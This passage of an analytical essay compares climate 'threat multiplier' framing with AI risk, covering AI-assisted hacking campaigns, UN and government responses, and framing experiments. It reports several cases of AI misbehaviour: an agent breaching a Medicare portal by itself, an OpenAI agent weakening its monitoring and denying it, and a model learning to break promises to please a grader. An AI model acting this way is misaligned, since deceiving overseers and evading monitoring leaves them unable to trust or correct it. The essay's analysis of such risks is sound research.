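A well-documented case of serious harm would refute the pure framing outright, but by the prime minister's account, the Medicare breach did little harm. The breach does show that an AI system can start an intrusion with no attacker behind it, so d, the risk that begins with AI, is above zero, at least for small harms. The absence of a disaster among so few cases is weak evidence about large harms. If one such incident in a thousand led to disaster, there would be a 98% chance of no disasters in 19 incidents, and about an 85% chance of at least one in 1,900.

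AI can also contribute to harm when it works as intended. In the weeks before the FBI's warning, technology outages across the United States hit Microsoft platforms and several federal agencies. According to Skinner, officials attributed most of them to technical problems rather than attacks. Johnson writes that the outages appeared to come partly from the mass patching of flaws that AI had found. If so, some hurried repairs of real flaws broke working systems.

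### Sorting the cases

The table leaves out Japan's breach figures because they are totals that combine many kinds of attack. The answers in the last column are judgements, since nobody can observe the same events without AI.

| Case | Who intended harm? | Who chose the steps? | Would it have happened without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on ConnectWise customers | State-aligned hackers | AI agents, with people overseeing them | Probably, but more slowly and against fewer customers |
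| Vapor Panda's campaign | Hackers | ARTEX, with people overseeing it | Probably, against fewer organisations |
| Attacks on South Korean financial institutions | Thieves | ARTEX and its operators | Depends on the thieves' own skill |
| Break-in at an Argentine healthcare organisation | A hacker | An AI agent | Depends on the hacker's own skill |
| Espionage with Claude Code | State-sponsored hackers | Mostly the agent | Probably, against fewer targets |
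| Binance theft | North Korean hackers | The hackers | Possibly, by another route |
| US outages | Nobody, in most cases | Software companies and technical staff | Some of them |
| Real systems reached during evaluations | Nobody | AI models | No |
| OpenAI's published cases, including the weakened monitoring | Nobody | AI agents | No |
| Medicare breach | Nobody | An AI agent | No |

The clearest difference between the cases is intention. AI agents chose the steps in both the Chinese espionage campaign and the Medicare breach, so knowing that an agent acted largely by itself is not enough to tell whether AI amplified a threat or was the source of one.

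Asking whether an event would have happened without AI can mean asking about that particular event or about how many events like it would occur. The Medicare breach would not have happened without AI, because it consisted of an agent's actions, but a human hacker might have broken into the same portal another day. The particular event matters for assigning responsibility, while estimating risk depends on the total number of such breaches, which the agent increased by one.

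Three cases fit neither half of the framing well. At Binance, AI was a weakness that an existing attacker exploited, so the theft counts as amplification only if that includes anything that makes a victim easier to rob. In the outages, the damage came from how people responded to what AI had found, though the AI had neither helped an attacker nor gone wrong. In the evaluations, people ordered an attack, so the intent to break in was human, but nobody meant to harm an outside system.

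The answer "nobody" is also disputable for the agent that denied weakening its monitoring. If it gave the false answer to mislead, the agent itself arguably intended something harmful. An investigator can answer the other two questions without deciding whether software can have intentions, which is a reason to ask all three.

### What companies choose to disclose

Most of the misbehaviour cases are public because the company that made the agent reported them. Suppose two developers each have 40 incidents in a year. One notices 20 and publishes them all, while the other notices four and publishes two. The more careful and open company then looks ten times as dangerous. OpenAI's 19 cases therefore can't show that its agents behave worse than those of a company that has published fewer.

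Reporting delays also distort the record. Most of OpenAI's 19 cases dated from May or June, but its agents didn't necessarily behave better in July. The company was still adding cases in October, and the Australian government waited about three months to hear about a breach of its own system. Monthly counts will tend to show an improvement in the most recent months because reports from those months haven't come out yet.

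The bias probably also makes the public record understate how much of the harm begins with AI systems themselves rather than with people misusing them, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much. A hacked company knows that it has lost something, and a regulator may require it to say so, as in Japan. When an agent misbehaves inside the company that built it, there may be no outside victim to complain. Companies also have less incentive to report misbehaviour than misuse. Anthropic's espionage report made the company look vigilant for catching foreign spies, while a report about a company's own agent weakening its monitoring makes the product look unsafe.

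## What the framing leads governments to do

### Plans for military bases

The climate plans that armed forces made after 2007 deal mostly with direct harm to the forces. The Pentagon's *Climate Change Adaptation Roadmap* (2014) opened by calling climate change a threat multiplier, then divided the work into four areas: plans and operations, training and testing, buildings and land, and supply chains. Only the first has much to do with whether drought makes a foreign war more likely. The other three cover problems such as flooded runways, days too hot for training, and suppliers cut off by storms. The Pentagon published another plan in 2021, and NATO adopted an action plan on climate and security the same year.

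This emphasis on protecting bases is sensible, because a base commander can build a sea wall but can't settle a grazing dispute in Darfur. The wall is also worth having even if drought never causes a war. But protecting bases, for example by improving the drains at a Florida airfield, doesn't make farmers near Lake Chad any safer.

United Nations officials tried to act on the multiplier claim. Boulton (2022), in *PLAN E*, describes a UN "climate security mechanism" meant to bring climate risks into the organisation's general planning and risk assessments. Boulton also cites Busby's complaint that such efforts are a patchwork and that, despite all the discussion of threats, it remains unclear what anyone should do.

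### The veto of December 2021

On 13 December 2021 the Security Council voted on a draft resolution from Ireland and Niger that would have asked the Secretary-General to make climate-related security risk a central part of the UN's strategies for preventing conflict. More than 113 states had co-sponsored it. Twelve Council members voted in favour, India and Russia voted against, and China abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk*. Russia's vote was enough to defeat the draft because Russia is a permanent member with a veto.

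Germany had circulated an earlier draft in July 2020, but it did not reach a vote. China, Russia and the United States opposed it, with the strongest opposition coming from the Trump administration, according to the Indian news site The Wire. By December 2021 Joe Biden was president, and the United States voted for the Irish and Nigerien draft.

The three countries that withheld their support gave different reasons:

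- **Russia:** Vassily Nebenzia said the draft diverted attention from the deep-rooted causes of conflict in particular countries. He also warned that a direct link between climate change and international security could have a whole range of consequences.
- **India:** T. S. Tirumurti objected to the forum. All states negotiate by consensus under the UN's climate treaty, whereas most developing countries have no seat on the Council. He accused rich countries of using security to hide their failure to deliver on promises of climate finance.
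- **China:** Zhang Jun warned against the securitisation of climate issues. He said the most important step was to cut emissions, which the draft did not address, and that it could give developed countries new excuses to avoid their responsibilities.

India rejected the draft but not the multiplier claim. In his full statement, *Action on Draft resolution on Security in the Context of Climate Change*, Tirumurti (2021) accepted that climate change "may have even exacerbated conflicts" in the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara, and other parts of Africa. But he thought it misleading to view conflicts mainly in terms of climate. A government can agree that drought worsens a war and still disagree about which institution should deal with drought.

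Russia offered an alternative text limited to the Sahel, and India supported it. Whatever their motives, a regional approach fits the conflict research fairly well, because drought seems to lead to violence only under certain local conditions. Norway's ambassador, Mona Juul, who supported the general draft, said it would help "climate-proof" conflict prevention without taking over the work of other UN bodies. A general instruction to look for climate risks could also apply to a country before fighting put it on the Council's agenda.

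The peace research institute SIPRI judged that the draft's main purpose was symbolic, although it made specific requests. Some supporters had doubted whether a vote was wise. According to the conflict-prevention organisation Crisis Group, France had urged Ireland to avoid a showdown because it feared that a Russian veto would set back the Council's discussions of climate. France, Kenya and Viet Nam voted for the draft but did not co-sponsor it.

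### The case against security language

The political scientist Daniel Deudney had made China's objection to securitisation more than thirty years earlier. He argued in a 1990 article, and in a shorter version the next year, that environmental damage and military threats have little in common. Not everything that kills people is a security threat, or disease and road accidents would count too. Pollution spreads mostly regardless of borders, while national security is about defending one country. Unlike a military attack, environmental harm is almost never deliberate. Armies are secretive and hierarchical, whereas protecting the environment requires changes in how millions of people farm, build and travel.

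Deudney also feared that people would look for a foreign enemy, because they associate national security with war and feel strongly about it. Americans might worry more about deforestation in Brazil than at home. At an extreme, a government might use a neighbour's pollution to justify intervention. He doubted that even the sense of urgency would help for long, because people respond to crises with hasty remedies and soon lose interest.

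The framing had already begun to influence spending. Congress had adopted a $200 million proposal from Sam Nunn, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, to use military facilities for environmental research and monitoring. Using existing satellites and ships can save money, but it puts the armed forces in charge of work that a civilian agency could do.

Betsy Hartmann, a scholar of population and development, focused on how security language depicts poor people. *Climate chains* describes predictions from 2007 of "climate refugees" spilling across the globe and causing havoc. In a 2010 article, Hartmann traced such images to older theories that blamed poor farmers for ruining their land and then fleeing it. She warned that American defence interests could use these images to militarise development aid and distort climate policy. CNA's first report is open to this criticism because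 it traced a path from hunger in poor countries to extremism and then to American intervention. The report presented the people least responsible for climate change partly as a danger to those most responsible.

Goodman and Baudu published a history and defence of the phrase in 2023. They acknowledge that people dispute the term, and they cite a description of it as having "set a baseline for how to talk about the issue". Their definition answers part of the criticism, because it doesn't describe migrants as the threat or imply that soldiers should respond. But a careful definition doesn't prevent others from using the phrase differently, and European officials soon listed migration among the threats.

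A broader reply is that Deudney's idea of security was too narrow. *Reading Old Magazines* (2009), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that the Iraq war had made Americans wary of preventive wars, so an invasion over pollution was unlikely. It also argued that the Pentagon's attention to the environment showed that Deudney had lost the debate. The point about Iraq is reasonable, but the Pentagon's attention shows only that linking the environment to security was popular there, which is what Deudney was worried about.

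There is more evidence against the fear that security language brings emergency powers. In *Emergency measures?*, McDonald (2024) compares how the United States, Britain and Australia treated terrorism and climate change during the "war on terror". Terrorism led to wars and controversial domestic laws, while climate change led to no exceptional measures. McDonald attributes much of the difference to the beliefs of the governments in power. The comparison draws heavily on strategy documents from 2002 and 2003, before Goodman's phrase existed, so it can't show the phrase's effects. But the later record of base plans, debates and a failed resolution doesn't look like emergency rule either.

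Boulton accepts that threat language is dangerous, especially when people attach the threat to a particular group, but argues that leaving climate change out of mainstream security strategy is now even riskier. Marc Levy, a political scientist at Columbia, doubted that the security label was needed. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Greening of National Security?* reports his view that the United States may have dealt so effectively with ozone depletion in the late 1980s because people saw it as a public health and chemical hazard. He thought security alarm might also have drawn attention to the cost of acting. The ozone case shows that governments can act quickly without the security label, although one success can't show that the label would have done harm.

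### Whether a security frame wins support

Advocates of security language expected it to persuade people who were unmoved by environmental appeals, especially conservatives. Survey experiments have tested this by giving similar groups of people different arguments for the same cause.

In an early test of the framing, Myers and colleagues (2012) had 1,127 Americans read an article about climate change that emphasised the environment, public health or national security, and mark the sentences that made them hopeful or angry. The security article angered people who already doubted or dismissed climate change. One of the sentences that angered them most was about the Pentagon's Quadrennial Defense Review. The health article produced the most hope overall. The experiment measured emotions, though, and people angered by an article may still support policies such as building a sea wall.

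The anger may have come from hearing a military argument without a military speaker. Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019), in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, tested this with 1,850 people recruited online. The security message described migration and conflict over land and water, much as CNA had. When the message came from military leaders, readers believed more strongly that climate change threatened national security than when it had no named source. But they were no more supportive of laws promoting renewable energy and no more convinced that climate change was happening. When the same message came from climate scientists, support for such laws fell.

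These results are fragile. The full sample alone involved 56 comparisons (two messages, four named sources and seven outcomes), so chance would produce about three "significant" results at the usual 5% threshold even if the source never mattered. Another American experiment found that naming the military as the source generally weakened belief in climate change.

The type of security argument also matters. *Climate Change as a National Security Issue* (Gainous and Merry, 2022) compared messages about global instability, local threats and dependence on foreign energy. The energy message had the strongest effect, but it moved Republicans towards concern about climate change and Democrats away from it. The message about global instability, which is closest to Goodman's phrase, had a weaker effect.

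The largest of these experiments found much the same pattern in Europe. Lindahl, Engström and colleagues surveyed 12,325 people in six countries for *How framing and crisis saliency can reshape political coalitions* (2026). Half read about Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the need for secure energy, and half read about floods, droughts and the need to avoid further climate change. Everyone then rated the same three energy policies on a scale from 1 to 7. Average support was 4.79 after the energy introduction and 4.76 after the climate one, a difference small enough to be easily explained by chance.

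The average concealed opposite reactions. Compared with the energy introduction, the climate one raised support among people who said that climate change had most altered their view of the future. It lowered support among those who named the economy or immigration. Lindahl and colleagues write the average effect as the sum of each group's effect multiplied by its share of the population:

average effect = s₁δ₁ + s₂δ₂ + …

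In the sample, 24% of people put climate first, and 41% put the economy or immigration first. If, hypothetically, the climate introduction raised support by 0.2 points in the first group and lowered it by 0.12 in the second, the two effects would nearly cancel out. A politician who changed the argument would gain some supporters and lose about as many.

A survey of the public can't measure how defence officials and senators respond, so these experiments don't show that Goodman chose badly. But words that worked in the Pentagon may not persuade voters. The review *Communicating the health implications of global environmental change* describes a study of 7,500 adults in which messages about health won more support for climate policy than messages about the environment, the economy or migration.

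### Where AI measures act

Governments and companies can act on the person who wants to do harm, on that person's access to AI, or on the AI system itself. In the formula that adds the multiplied threats to d, the risk that begins with AI, the first kind of measure mainly lowers the baselines, the second mainly lowers the multipliers, and the third mainly lowers d.

Police and sanctions target the people behind an attack, so they can't stop an agent that nobody told to attack. Much of the Five Eyes agencies' advice is instead about how potential victims can fix the flaws that any intruder would use. Fixing those flaws can also stop an AI agent that breaks in by itself, if it relies on them.

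Anthropic's November 2026 release of its newest model is an example of limiting access. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model released in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. If the screening works, defenders gain more than attackers do. But both forms share the same model, so if training had given it a tendency to deceive its users, restricting access to Mythos would reduce the number of places where it could do damage but would not remove the tendency.

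OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed limiting AI systems themselves. On 30 November 2026 they suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a company be required to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Such limits would also restrain misuse, since a less capable model gives an attacker less help.

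The proposal depends on how ability is measured. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, and that limiting models by it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. In the experiment by Højmark and colleagues, a model became more willing during this kind of training to break its promises to please a grader. A limit on the wrong measure could therefore make AI systems less trustworthy, even if it kept their measured ability down.

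The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers both misuse and loss of control. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI law. For the most capable models, its chapter on safety and security lists four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Signatories have to assess all four. They also have to protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, from theft by outsiders and from insider threats, which under the code include a model that copies itself out of the company.

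The table shows what each measure mainly acts on.

| Measure | Human attacker | Access to AI | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests and sanctions | Yes | No | No |
| Restricted release of Claude Mythos 5.2 | No | Yes | No |
| Altman and Brockman's proposed limits | No | Indirectly | Yes |
| EU code: assessing help with weapons and hacking | No | Yes | No |
| EU code: assessing loss of control | No | No | Yes |
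| EU code: protecting model weights | No | Yes | Yes |

### Does the framing crowd out work on the source?

A government that thinks of AI as a multiplier has good reason to spend its money on stopping attackers. It already has police, spies and cyber agencies, and they can point to far more victims than researchers who study misaligned AI can. Those researchers also compete with the agencies for the same scarce experts and computers. The framing also encourages governments to give AI quickly to their own soldiers and cyber defenders, because it treats AI as something that makes its users stronger. That could make matters worse by putting more AI agents in sensitive systems before anyone knows how reliable they are.

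Deudney's warning that in environmental matters the enemy is "we", not "they", also applies to AI. A misaligned system would come from home, built by a domestic company with its government's encouragement. Officials who look for the danger in Beijing or Pyongyang may overlook companies in California, and may see safety rules as helping a rival. Security language can also be abused to justify excessive controls. Boulton quotes a warning from Nick Bostrom, the philosopher behind the paper-clip example, that speculative talk of risk could be used to justify "costly and potentially oppressive security bureaucracies".

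The American statement to the Security Council in September 2025 is some evidence for crowding out. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, gave the statement, according to the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*. He rejected centralised international control of AI and listed "climate catastrophism and so-called 'existential risks'" among the dangers to progress, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. Six months later Gabbard, from the same administration, told senators that AI would accelerate cyber threats. An administration can therefore accept that AI multiplies threats while dismissing the largest dangers that might begin with AI itself. The example isn't clear-cut, because Gabbard also mentioned machines that might act against Americans' interests. The multiplier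 framing also may not have caused the dismissal, since Kratsios grouped existential risk with climate change and social equity, which suggests that he objected to a set of political causes.

The argument that the framing draws attention to the source of the threat starts with the same meeting. The Council discussed AI because its members regarded it as a matter of peace and security, and they invited Bengio, who warned them about misalignment as well as misuse. Work on the two problems also overlaps. A team that can test whether a model will help make a virus has the access, staff and computers to test whether it deceives its users, and records of what an agent did can expose either a hacker or a disobedient agent. An official who hires such a team because of terrorism has therefore already paid for much of what is needed to test for misalignment.

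In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and emphasised weapons, cyberattacks and crime. That July the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on keeping advanced AI under control, and by September British ministers were telling the UN Security Council that the institute had more dedicated researchers than anywhere else in the world. This is limited evidence that security language doesn't crowd out work on the source of the threat, because without the new name the institute might have spent even more on alignment, or might have lost its budget altogether.

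Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a related fear in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 people, headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk made readers more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias. People seem able to worry about both at once. But the experiments didn't test whether reading about hackers makes people worry less about loss of control, which is the question here. They also measured worry, not spending, and a ministry that hires ten people to study ransomware can't spend the same salaries on misalignment.

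Budgets would provide better evidence. Researchers could record how much each government spends on addressing attackers, access and AI systems, and see whether the shares change after officials adopt "threat multiplier" language. Even for climate change, where that language is nearly two decades old, Germanwatch's *Climate Change as a Threat to Security* finds little systematic comparison of how governments frame the issue. For AI, spending would also be hard to classify, because a budget line for "model testing" could pay for work on either misuse or misalignment.
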